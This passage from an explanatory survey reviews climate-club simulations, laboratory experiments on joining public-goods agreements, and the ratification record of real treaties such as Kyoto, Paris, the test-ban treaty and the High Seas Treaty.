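The gain from tariffs also helps the club start. At the same carbon price, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2 percent tariff even if it were the only member, more than the $8.2 billion that joining would otherwise cost it. The club therefore needs no critical mass at low carbon prices, but only because outsiders in this model don't retaliate.

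Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. The table shows what happened with tariffs.

| Carbon price | Cut in world emissions if every region joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% brings in every region |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% brings in every region |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% doesn't bring in every region |

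Participation rose with the tariff at every carbon price. At $25, a 1 percent tariff left six regions outside. At $50, two regions stayed out even with a 6 percent tariff, but the club raised world income by $228 billion a year while its tariffs wasted only $0.7 billion. In six of the 44 tests, the search found no stable coalition and kept cycling through several of similar size. At $50 with a 2 percent tariff, for example, those coalitions averaged about three members.

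Without tariffs, participation is even lower than the basic model's limit of three, because a small group can't choose modest terms for itself when the carbon price is fixed in advance. When Nordhaus let identical countries choose their own terms, he found stable coalitions of two or three. If ten such countries formed pairs, the average carbon price would double, but only to a fifth of the ideal level. When he started the search with the industrialized countries that had binding targets under Kyoto, every run without tariffs ended with no members.

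Across the 40 tests with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent and the European Union in 83 percent, compared with 63 percent for China, 53 percent for India and 45 percent for South Africa. Countries that trade a lot have more to lose from tariffs, and those that emit little for each dollar of output can meet the carbon price cheaply. South Africa emits a lot for each dollar of output, so it loses whether it joins and adopts the carbon price or stays out and faces the tariff.

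These differences also affect what price each region would want. With a social cost of carbon of $25 and a 5 percent tariff, South Africa would prefer a club price of $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. All of them would prefer a modest club to none. Nordhaus found that even regions that stay out usually benefit, because they gain more from members' emissions cuts than they lose from low tariffs.

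His results hardly changed when he divided climate damage differently among regions or altered the tariff rate that would most benefit the country imposing it. They were much more sensitive to the cost of cutting emissions, especially at $50 and $100, and most sensitive to the social cost of carbon.

### Why the founders matter

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour use a more detailed model of trade, with 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. They first ask how much carbon border charges could achieve without a club. If each government set the carbon tax that was best for its own country, world emissions would fall by 5.4 percent. Adding the best possible border taxes would cut the remaining emissions by 1.3 percent, whereas ideal carbon pricing worldwide would cut them by 37.6 percent. The 3.4 percent figure in the previous section comes from this comparison.

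They give three reasons for the poor result. Their border taxes depend on the average emissions of a whole foreign industry, so a single firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner. Industries that trade little produce more than 80 percent of the emissions from production, and border taxes don't apply to goods that aren't traded internationally. Lower demand for fuel also makes it cheaper, so countries without a carbon tax burn more of it.

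In their version of the climate club, founding countries commit to membership and announce a carbon price. The other countries then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with one another and tax trade with outsiders at the rates that most benefit the members, and outsiders retaliate in the same way. The researchers looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would join, so that no country would have to impose the penalties.

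| Founders | Highest carbon price that every country accepts | Cut in world emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The founders matter so much because only they penalise the first countries to join for staying out. With the European Union and the United States as founders and a price of $53, the first to join include Canada, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea, which have close trade ties with them. Staying out then costs other countries more. Russia joins in the second round, Japan and Mexico in the fourth, China in the fifth, and India and Australia in the sixth. At a higher price, countries stop joining before all of them are members.

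China is a valuable founder because its large market makes the penalties heavier from the start. But making it a founder also removes the need to persuade it. Each founder in the model must be better off than it is today, but it need not lose by leaving once the others have joined. Part of the increase from 45 to 68 percent may therefore come from assuming that China, the largest emitter, is committed, which is the kind of assumption Finus criticized in older models.

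### More members or a higher price

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour require every country to join. In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) instead looks for the combination of members, carbon price and tariff that would be best for the world, given that countries can leave alone or in groups.

A higher carbon price makes each member cut emissions more but causes some members to leave. Suppose that each $10 of the carbon price cuts members' emissions by 3 percent. A price of $130 in countries with 75 percent of world emissions would then reduce world emissions by about 29 percent. A price of $110 in countries with 95 percent would reduce them by about 31 percent, and members would avoid the most expensive cuts.

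In Bourany's model, the best club has a carbon price of $110 and a 50 percent tariff on outsiders' goods. Every country joins except Russia and some other former Soviet states, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria. If free riding were impossible, the best price would be $130 and all countries would take part. But several countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa would refuse to join a club at that price, no matter how high the tariff. They gain less from trading with the club than the high carbon price would cost them, so even a tariff that ended this trade would not make joining worthwhile.

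The oil and gas exporters stay out partly because the 50 percent tariff doesn't apply to fossil fuels. When Bourany added tariffs on oil and gas, all countries joined and the club could reach the ideal carbon price. This may also explain why Russia and Saudi Arabia join in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulations, where the penalties cover energy.

Carbon border charges were again a weak substitute for tariffs. Producing a dollar's worth of goods typically emits about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a charge of $100 per tonne adds about 3 percent to the price. To put as much pressure on outsiders as the 50 percent tariff, the club would have to charge $1,250 per tonne on imports, more than ten times what its own members pay.

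### Two leaders and many followers

A club can also attract more countries by asking less of some of them, as Iverson's two-tier club does. Iverson tested the idea by checking every possible group of leaders, or first tier, among eleven large economies. Smaller countries could only follow.

Three climate clubs were stable in the simulations, each pairing the European Union with the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. The club with the United States is by far the most effective. It sets a carbon price at 60 percent of the social cost of carbon and makes other countries charge 42 percent as much. The world then makes about a third of the ideal emissions cuts, compared with 7 percent if all countries act alone.

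The United States would gain only $3.6 billion a year if the United Kingdom led in its place, while the world would lose about $320 billion a year, so other countries could easily afford to pay the United States to lead. China has a much stronger reason to remain a follower, since it gains almost $70 billion a year in the second tier and would lose $10 billion by moving to the first.

The tariffs needed to make followers comply range from less than 1 percent for Canada and the United Kingdom to about 5 percent for Brazil and Australia. The United States, one of the leaders, is the hardest country to hold to the agreement. The European Union would have to threaten it with tariffs of more than 7 percent to make it charge the carbon price that is best for the two of them together. If the two didn't threaten each other and each chose its own price, the world would make only 16 percent of the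 ideal emissions cuts.

Iverson also calculates that an ordinary club of the European Union and the United States would achieve only 9 percent of the ideal cuts. This figure assumes that no other country joins, which makes the two-tier club look better by comparison. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the same two founders bring in every other country.

### The cost to China and India

The same carbon price can cost some countries much more than others. Xian Hu and colleagues estimated these differences in a 2026 paper, which the Harvard-China Project's *Carbon-Pricing Clubs Could Cut Global Emissions* summarizes. They chose the members of each club instead of searching for stable coalitions, and used the rules of the European Union's carbon border charge instead of a uniform tariff.

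A club of wealthy countries whose carbon price rose to $120 would cut world emissions by less than 1.5 percent by 2040, because leakage would cancel more than half of its members' cuts. If China and India also joined, emissions would fall by 13.5 percent and leakage would drop below 20 percent. But China's economy would be 1.4 percent smaller as a result, while the European Union's would be only 0.04 percent smaller.

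The researchers then let members charge different carbon prices. China's loss fell by more than half and India's turned into a gain, though the club cut emissions somewhat less. They also suggest attracting such countries with money, shared technology and better access to markets. Even without retaliation, members and outsiders each shift trade towards their own group. According to the Harvard-China Project, retaliatory tariffs could deepen this division.

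### Why the results differ

The four studies that search for stable clubs make quite different assumptions.

| Study | Harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide | Penalty on outsiders | Do outsiders retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | $12.50 to $100 | Tariff of up to 10% | No |
| Farrokhi and Lashkaripour | $156 | Import and export taxes, typically about 17% in total | Yes |
| Bourany | More than $130 | Tariff of 50%, except on fossil fuels | Not in the main version |
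| Iverson | $120 | Tariffs of up to about 5% on second-tier countries | No, because the terms are lenient |

Retaliation should make a club harder to start, as Hagen and Schneider's model showed. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow for it and still find that every country joins, but the founders in their model are very large and can't leave. Bourany found that retaliation can weaken or strengthen a club. It gives more members a reason to leave when the carbon price is high and the tariff moderate, but a club that is already large enough can threaten a trade war too damaging for outsiders to accept. Iverson avoids the problem by assuming that the larger the leaders' share of the world economy, the larger the fraction of their own carbon price they can demand without provoking retaliation. The 42 percent figure comes from this rule, which Iverson describes as ad hoc.

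A higher limit on tariffs makes a higher carbon price possible, but only if outsiders believe that members would impose the tariffs. By Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's estimates, a 50 percent tariff is well above the level that would benefit the members, although that level is higher in other trade models. Bourany's club would also have to impose the tariff permanently, because some countries never join.

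Higher damage estimates make cooperation more valuable and harder to achieve. Nordhaus's club performed well with a central damage estimate of about $24 per tonne. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour used $156, based on a later estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Even with heavier penalties and three committed founders, the highest carbon price that every country would accept was 57 percent of that. If the newer estimates are right, Nordhaus's finding that tariffs of 2 or 3 percent can secure the ideal carbon price no longer applies.

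How a model divides the damage among countries can also affect who leads. Iverson assigns about 11 percent of the damage to the United States. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour infer how much governments care about climate change from their environmental taxes, which gives the United States about 4 percent and the European Union 34 percent. A United States government that saw its share as 4 percent would have less reason to join Iverson's first tier.

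The studies also disagree about payments between countries. Nordhaus ruled them out because countries could argue endlessly over how to share the gains. Suppose three countries gain 300 in total and receive 100 each, but any two can agree on a new division. Two of them could take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. Bourany allows a fund that gives poorer countries part of the revenue from the carbon price. The fund helps them far more than it hurts rich countries, but free riding limits its size to about what governments promised at the 2024 climate summit in Baku, at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

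The order in which countries join matters most when a club needs a critical mass. Nordhaus lets regions join in groups, so they can avoid getting stuck waiting for one another. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour start with committed founders and add the countries that want to join, round by round. They assume that leaving damages a country's reputation, but they also checked that, even without this damage, no country apart from the founders would gain by leaving the final club on its own. Neither approach explains how the first governments would trust one another enough to begin.

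### What a simulation cannot establish

A simulation can show that joining would raise a country's income if the estimates are right, but it can't show that the government would join. Nordhaus deliberately leaves out party politics, ideology and short-sightedness. A coal-mining region or a steel industry might block membership even if the country as a whole would gain.

Researchers can test parts of these models against events. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour compared their model's predictions with how emissions changed as countries altered their carbon taxes between 2014 and 2022, and found no sign of systematic error. They call the test only suggestive because it covers just 19 countries and regions. It also tests how firms and households respond to carbon taxes, not how governments respond to threats. Nordhaus's model correctly implies that the Kyoto Protocol would struggle to keep its members,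 but the model predicts failure for every club without penalties, so one failed treaty is weak evidence for it.

Agreement between studies can also be less convincing when they share figures. Iverson takes the effects of tariffs and most of the costs of cutting emissions from Nordhaus, so an error in those figures would affect both studies. Results can also depend on how countries' output is measured. Earlier versions of Iverson's paper used market exchange rates instead of adjusting for differences in prices. Correcting this changed which first tiers were stable and considerably reduced the carbon price that the leaders would choose.

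All four models used to search for stable clubs treat membership as a single decision, but a real club would have to survive changes of government and a rising carbon price. Nordhaus says a model would need several periods to show whether penalties could hold a club together as its price rose. Cheaper clean technology could make keeping a club together easier, but Farrokhi and Lashkaripour leave out innovation in renewable energy.

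## Laboratory experiments on joining agreements

In the climate club simulations, a country joins whenever membership would make it better off. Experimenters have paid volunteers to play countries to test whether people behave this way.

### How the experiments work

Volunteers, usually students, sit at linked computers in groups of three to twelve without knowing who else is in their group. Each decides whether to join an agreement and how much to pay into a common fund. In many versions, members automatically pay what the agreement requires. Everyone benefits from the fund, including those who pay nothing. The instructions usually don't mention climate change or treaties, so that the volunteers' opinions about these don't affect their choices.

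Suppose that six players have 10 points each, and that anyone who pays them into the fund gives every player 4.5 points. A player who pays alone loses 5.5 points, but if all six pay, each gains 17. Two players who pay together lose 1 point each, while three gain 3.5 each. As in the example of the coal plants, an agreement of three benefits its members, but if one leaves, the other two would lose by paying and so would stop. The theory therefore predicts three members.

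The experimenter sets these costs and benefits, so nobody has to estimate them as in a simulation. However, experiments that collect members' payments automatically can't test whether members would comply. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) let members break their promises and made them pay for enforcement. Contributions fell, partly because some members cheated and partly because an agreement now needed more members to be stable. Contributions rose again when the agreement required everyone to join.

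### Agreements without a threshold

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested the basic model in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. When an agreement required members to do what was best for them as a group, only a few players joined, as the model predicts. In theory, less demanding agreements should have attracted more members, but they didn't.

Players did much better when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. More players joined, and members contributed more. This may be because nobody had to contribute more than they had proposed. The experiment supports the prediction that coalitions will be small, but not the idea that modest terms are enough to enlarge them. How members set the terms also seems to matter.

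### Voting on a minimum participation threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let players choose a minimum participation threshold before deciding whether to join. Players were in groups of six, with the payoffs in the example above. In each of 20 rounds, they voted for a threshold from one to six, and the number with the most votes won. They then joined or refused one at a time, and could see how many others had already joined. If enough players joined to meet the threshold, each member paid 10 points. Otherwise nobody paid.

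All six contributions were useful in half the groups, while only the first three were useful in the rest, so those groups did best with three players paying and three free riding. Theory predicts that both kinds of group will choose the best threshold and that enough players will then join.

| | All six contributions useful | Only the first three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | Six | Three |
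| Rounds in which groups chose it | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Rounds in which the agreement then formed | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Rounds with an agreement of any size | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 80% | 32% |

The prediction held well when an agreement required every player to join. When it required only three, players often stopped a profitable agreement from forming. Each of the three members would have gained 3.5 points from the agreement, and each of the three outsiders 13.5. Of the 31 failures under a threshold of three, 18 occurred because a player who had voted for that threshold then refused to join, apparently wanting three others to form the agreement instead.

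Groups also chose a threshold of six in 31 of the 120 rounds in which only three contributions were useful. If all six players join, each gains 3.5, the same as each member of a three-player agreement. The extra contributions therefore only stop three players from doing better by staying out, and they reduce the total gain from 51 points to 21. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some real treaties may have inefficiently high thresholds for the same reason.

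Their explanation is that some people dislike earning less than others. In a standard version, a player values an outcome at their own earnings minus a fraction of the average amount by which the others are ahead. A member of the three-player agreement earns 10 points less than three of the other five players, an average of 6 points across all five. If the fraction is more than about 0.58, the amount subtracted is larger than the gain of 3.5 points and the player refuses.

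The 120 rounds in each column came from only six groups, so a few stubborn players could have had a large effect. But when the researchers later reshuffled players so that no group met twice, players still often blocked agreements that allowed free riding.

A threshold below full membership also gives players a reason to be the first to refuse, because someone else must then join for the threshold to be met. McEvoy's *Not It* found that players were more likely to rush to opt out when free riding paid more.

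### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) studied institutions that punish their own members for failing to contribute. In each round, four players had 20 points each and said whether they were willing to join. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and voted on whether to form the institution, which required a unanimous vote. To keep the game simple, the computer made members contribute all their points instead of punishing those who didn't. In a separate test with real punishments, players learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same.

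In one treatment, each point contributed gave every player 0.4 points. If three players went ahead with the institution, each ended the round with about 23 points instead of 20, after sharing the small cost of running it. The fourth player could keep 20 points and receive 24 from the others' contributions, finishing with 44. In another treatment, the return to every player was 0.65 points per point contributed, so even two members could gain by going ahead.

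| Players willing to join | Went ahead when a point gave each player 0.4 | Went ahead when a point gave each player 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3% | 38% |
| Three | 23% | 37% |
| Four | 69% | 91% |

Players rejected most agreements that left someone outside, although players who cared only about money in that round would have gone ahead with three members under both returns. But a single refusal was enough to stop an agreement, so most individual votes may still have favoured the unequal deal, as the theory predicts. If players voted independently, an approval rate of 23 percent means that each voted yes about 61 percent of the time, and one of 37 percent means about 72 percent.

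Self-interest could also explain some of the refusals, because the same four people played together for 20 rounds. Kosfeld and colleagues describe four groups in which one player dropped out of a full agreement and the other three refused to continue without them. In three of these groups, the player soon came back and the full agreement resumed. Refusing cost the other players a little in one round but earned them more later. Later earnings can't explain why players in McEvoy and colleagues' reshuffled groups also refused, so a dislike of inequality probably plays a part too.

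These refusals are relevant to whether nine countries would really abandon a treaty because the tenth stayed out. Many players carried out a similar threat even though it cost them money. If governments were as unwilling to support free riders, high participation thresholds would be more credible than the theory suggests. They would also be riskier, since some governments might abandon a treaty that was still worth having.

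When agreements formed, they were usually larger than the theory predicts. At the lower return, the smallest profitable group had three members, but 83 percent of agreements included all four players. At the higher return, the smallest profitable group had two members, but 68 percent of agreements included all four. Agreements formed in only 43 percent of rounds at the lower return and 60 percent at the higher one, though both figures rose as players gained experience. The option to form an agreement raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which could easily be due to chance.

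Full agreements among four people may be weak evidence about agreements among two hundred countries. In a 2025 experiment, researchers compared groups of four, eight and twelve, with the same gain from forming an institution in each. Almost no institutions formed in groups of eight. The survey *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* lists the cost of the institution, remaining opportunities to free ride and too few chances to learn as the main obstacles in such experiments, and climate negotiations often involve all three.

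### Avoiding a catastrophe

Theory predicts that countries will cooperate to avoid a catastrophe if they know the exact threshold that triggers it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before deciding, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

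When the danger point was fixed at 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one player contributed far less than promised. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the danger point was still 150, all ten groups succeeded. When the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all ten failed, and so did ten more groups that knew neither the danger point nor the loss.

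When players didn't know the danger point, they proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips instead of 150, but contributed only about half as many chips as when they knew it. About four in five broke their pledge, whereas almost everyone kept it when they knew the danger point.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to fail. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses the €0.05 it would have returned, for a net saving of €0.95. If the danger point could be anywhere within a range of R chips, holding back one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by up to 1/R, an expected loss of €15/R. A player therefore has reason to contribute only if

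15/R ≥ 0.95,

which means that R can be at most 15.8 chips.

| Danger point | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 10 chips, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed each still had at least a 30 percent chance. With a range of 20, no group avoided the catastrophe. Cooperation therefore broke down close to where the formula predicts. The success rates in the first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and may come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

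The theory was less accurate about what players did after cooperation broke down. It predicts that nobody will contribute, but in the 2012 experiment only about 30 percent of players contributed nothing when they didn't know the danger point. Slightly more contributed exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. These contributions helped their groups but fell far short of the amount needed to avoid the catastrophe.

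*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports an experiment in which some groups received an early warning that reduced their uncertainty about the danger point, as better science could for a real one. A warning that narrowed the uncertainty to within 10 percent of the danger point increased cooperation, though not reliably, while one that narrowed it to within 30 percent didn't help. The paper also cites earlier evidence that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain danger point than when there is none. Warning governments about a danger point may therefore be useful even if nobody can say exactly where it is.

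### Making trade depend on cooperation

A trade penalty can give countries a reason to cooperate even when no danger point is known. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in groups of five. At first, players gained from trading with one another whether or not they contributed to a public good. Every five rounds, they voted on whether to link trade to contributions, so that contributors and non-contributors would no longer gain from trading with each other.

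When trade was worth a lot, players in the linked game gained from contributing only if at least three of the other four players also contributed. When trade was worth less, they gained only if all four did. The researchers also compared two ways of deciding whether to link. In some groups, a single vote for linking was enough and nobody had to contribute. In others, linking needed three votes when trade was worth a lot and four when it was worth less, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute.

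| Who could link the issues | Value of trade | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one player | High | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Any one player | Low | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| A binding majority | High | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| A binding majority | Low | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Linking trade to contributions raised contributions substantially in most cases. By the end, groups that kept trade separate were contributing between 17 and 36 percent of what they could. But when one player could impose the link and trade was worth less, linked groups never earned significantly more than unlinked ones, because their higher contributions didn't make up for the trade they lost when some players failed to cooperate. Groups also found it hard to recover from such failures. In 15 of 18 cases where one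 player could impose the link, they either failed again or gave up on linking.

When linking required a majority vote with a binding commitment to contribute, players took longer to try it but almost always succeeded. A majority vote without that commitment did no better than letting one player decide, so the commitment seems to matter more than the vote. This supports the theoretical case for combining trade penalties with a minimum participation threshold, so that no country has to bear the cost of a club that is too small to succeed.

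Under a binding majority, the link took effect only if enough others made the same commitment, so in theory players had nothing to lose by voting for it, but many voted against it at first. Those who never played the linked game did not expect others to cooperate more in it than in the unlinked game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, likewise found that many groups kept choosing an ordinary Prisoners' Dilemma over a game in which cooperation could sustain itself. The groups that eventually switched did better than those that didn't. Supporters of a climate club may therefore have trouble persuading others to try it, even if it would work.

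*Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a club under harsher conditions. It compared a club with four other sets of rules, using 315 students in groups of three, each made up of one small, one medium and one large "country". Club members promised to contribute if at least one other player joined, and to punish anyone who didn't contribute. Punishing cost them money, unlike the small tariffs in Nordhaus's simulations, and punished players could retaliate.

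With the club, players contributed 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when they could only choose whether to contribute. The evidence for this increase is fairly weak, because there were only 21 groups under each set of rules. Average earnings fell from 14.8 to 13.7 points a round, because punishment and retaliation reduced earnings by more than the extra contributions raised them. Many players free rode despite the threat of penalties, although in the theory penalties deter free riding so well that nobody has to impose them. Of the players who chose not to contribute, 60 percent also chose to retaliate if anyone punished them.

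Small players lost the most from the club, earning 12.8 points a round with it and 15.3 without it, while large players earned slightly more with it. Each punishment took 8 points from a small player and 2 from a large one, to reflect the greater harm that trade sanctions usually do to small countries.

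## What the record of real treaties shows

A government that ratifies a treaty may be risking a steel industry or the next election, while volunteers in a laboratory risk a few euros. Researchers have thousands of these government decisions to study. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa put the number of international environmental agreements at more than 3,000 in *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this research.

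More than 73 percent of the environmental agreements made since 1945 have only two or three members, according to a count cited in *Environmental agreements as clubs* (Morin, Brandi and Schwab, 2023). The basic model predicts coalitions of that size, but the count hardly supports it, because the prediction concerns problems that many countries share. When two countries share a lake, for example, there is usually no other country that could join an agreement about it. Some agreements on widely shared problems include nearly every country in the world.

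### Large memberships and modest terms

According to Bellelli and colleagues, participation is commonly higher than the theory predicts, governments rarely break environmental agreements, and members have seldom used penalties. Whether this contradicts the theory depends on how much the agreements require. The theory's limit of three members applies to countries that make deep cuts, and researchers often can't tell whether a treaty's members are doing more than they would have without it.

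One study found that members of a 1988 European agreement on nitrogen oxides cut emissions more than they would have without it. Another found no such effect for the Helsinki Protocol, a 1985 European agreement on sulphur.

Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders can overstate the treaty's effect. Suppose that members cut sulphur emissions by 40 percent and similar countries outside the treaty cut theirs by 15 percent. The treaty caused the whole difference only if its members would otherwise have behaved like the outsiders. But countries that can cut cheaply are more likely to join, and the cost of cutting helped explain which countries joined the Helsinki Protocol. In that case, some of the difference would have appeared without the treaty.

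There is better evidence that demanding terms keep countries out. Thomas Bernauer, Tobias Böhmelt and Vally Koubi studied 200 agreements and found that tighter obligations reduced participation, as the models of shallow agreements predict, but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. This fits Barrett's view that participation is a harder problem than compliance, but governments may also accept inspections more readily when they have promised only what they intended to do anyway.

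These studies measure depth crudely, often by checking whether a treaty contains features such as binding obligations and dispute procedures. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 agreements, uses word count, although a long treaty can require very little.

Payments also seem to increase participation, as the example of coastal and inland countries suggested they would. Treaties that offer developing countries money or technical assistance attract more ratifications. Developing countries ratify about 43 percent of the environmental treaties open to them, compared with about 57 percent for high-income countries, so payments could still raise their participation.

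### How one ratification affects the next

In the ten-country example, joining becomes less attractive as the coalition grows. The fourth country to join would lose 1.5 and the tenth would lose 31.5. If governments reasoned this way, each ratification would make the next one less likely.

In a study of 258 agreements, Bellelli and colleagues estimated that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 percent if all its neighbours ratify. This looks more like the critical mass in a climate club than like free riding. But neighbours may also ratify together because they have similar incomes and share the same polluted sea, and statistical methods can only partly separate these causes from the neighbours' influence on each other. A study of the Kyoto Protocol found no significant influence from neighbours, though it did find one from trading partners' investments in green projects.

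Powerful countries can influence whether others join a treaty. The European Union supported the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 agreement on genetically modified organisms, but the United States opposed it as a threat to its farm exports. Christina Schneider and Johannes Urpelainen found that countries tended to side with whichever of the two they depended on more, economically or diplomatically. In most models of climate clubs, members can put pressure on outsiders, but no powerful outsider tries to stop others from joining.

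The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, a country was less likely to ratify Kyoto if more of its domestic institutions could block ratification, and countries whose constitutions require more than a simple majority in parliament ratify fewer treaties. Environmental groups appear to speed ratification, but researchers have found no clear effect of industrial lobbying. Bellelli and colleagues suggest that industry waits to lobby until a government is deciding how to carry out the treaty.

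### Do minimum participation thresholds speed ratification?

Almost all environmental agreements have a minimum participation threshold, so there are few without one to compare them with. The most direct evidence in the survey is Justin Leinaweaver's 2012 study of 55 regional and global agreements. Agreements with participation thresholds and precise targets tended to attract more ratifications, supposedly because both made the commitment more credible.

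*Reaching for the Threshold* also argues that thresholds help ratification. It classes them as provision-point mechanisms, which work like a fundraising appeal that collects pledges only if the total reaches a set amount.

This effect is hard to separate from negotiators' reasons for choosing a threshold. Suppose 150 governments are keen on one treaty and only 25 on another. Negotiators might set the threshold at 60 for the first and 10 for the second. The first treaty would end up with more members even if the threshold had no effect on any government. But if negotiators use high thresholds mainly where they fear free riding, those treaties may attract few members despite the threshold, and a researcher would underestimate how much it helped.

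This selection problem affects every design feature that researchers study, because states write treaties that they expect others to join. Failed negotiations produce no treaty, so they never enter the data. Many studies also count every country in the world as a potential member of every agreement. A river treaty ratified by all five countries along the river would then appear to have a ratification rate below 3 percent. Bellelli and colleagues corrected for this by working out which countries could join each agreement.

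In the worldwide survey of climate delegates mentioned earlier, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, delegates from industrialized countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters. Those from countries in transition wanted emissions thresholds low enough for a treaty to start without them. The preference of the countries in transition fits the theory, because a country that hopes to free ride has good reason to avoid becoming pivotal.

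Most thresholds only set a number of countries, but some require particular countries or groups to join. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014) examined 74 treaties and found such requirements in only one of the 21 on human rights. This is a student paper with a small sample, but the result makes sense. A government that stops torturing prisoners doesn't lose industry or security because another government keeps torturing theirs, so it has less need to make its promise depend on who else joins.

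### Four entry-into-force clauses

Four well-known treaties show how differently thresholds can turn out.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialized countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |
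| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 states | September 2023 | January 2026 |

Recent environmental agreements have taken an average of four years to enter into force after signature, according to IDDRI's *The high seas biodiversity treaty*. Kyoto took almost seven years and Paris less than seven months.

The test-ban treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The negotiators chose these states because they had taken part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear reactors. More than 170 states have ratified, including 35 of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

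The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it, and the theory predicts that a treaty with such a requirement may never do so. Even if each government had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, all 44 would ratify only about 10 percent of the time. The theory also predicts that a treaty that isn't in force changes nothing, which fits the record less well. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear test explosion. The other nuclear powers may have had little wish to test, or the signatures and the treaty's monitoring network may have made testing politically harder.

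Once the United States had pulled out of Kyoto, the treaty couldn't reach its 55 percent threshold for taking effect without Russia. The United States had produced about 36 percent of the industrialized countries' emissions in 1990 and Russia about 17 percent, so neither could have blocked the treaty alone.

In theory, a country in this position can demand something in return, and Russia secured benefits before it ratified. In 2001, the other parties roughly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help Kyoto's prospects. Russia ratified that November. The trade talks had their own history, so it's not certain that they led Russia to ratify. Russia hardly needed compensation for the cost of the treaty, because its emissions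 had fallen far below its target after the Soviet economy collapsed.

When the United States, the largest emitter, refused to join Kyoto, the other governments went ahead without it. This supports the theorists who doubt that countries would carry out a threat to abandon a treaty if one of them refused to join.

No country had this much power over the Paris Agreement. China and the United States together produced about 38 percent of world emissions, too little to block the treaty even if both had refused to ratify it. Ratifying also demanded little of governments, because they had written their own pledges. Either difference from Kyoto could explain why Paris took effect so quickly, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the threshold.

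The High Seas Treaty covers marine life beyond national waters. According to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*, Palau ratified it first, in January 2024, and Sierra Leone and Morocco became the 60th and 61st countries to do so in September 2025. In the threshold models, countries that aren't needed stay out, so ratifications should have stopped at about this point.

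Governments kept ratifying the High Seas Treaty after it reached its participation threshold. Ratifications averaged 2.5 a month in the two years before that point and more than three a month in the year after. The treaty had 86 parties by 17 March 2026, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2026), and 100 by 23 September, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

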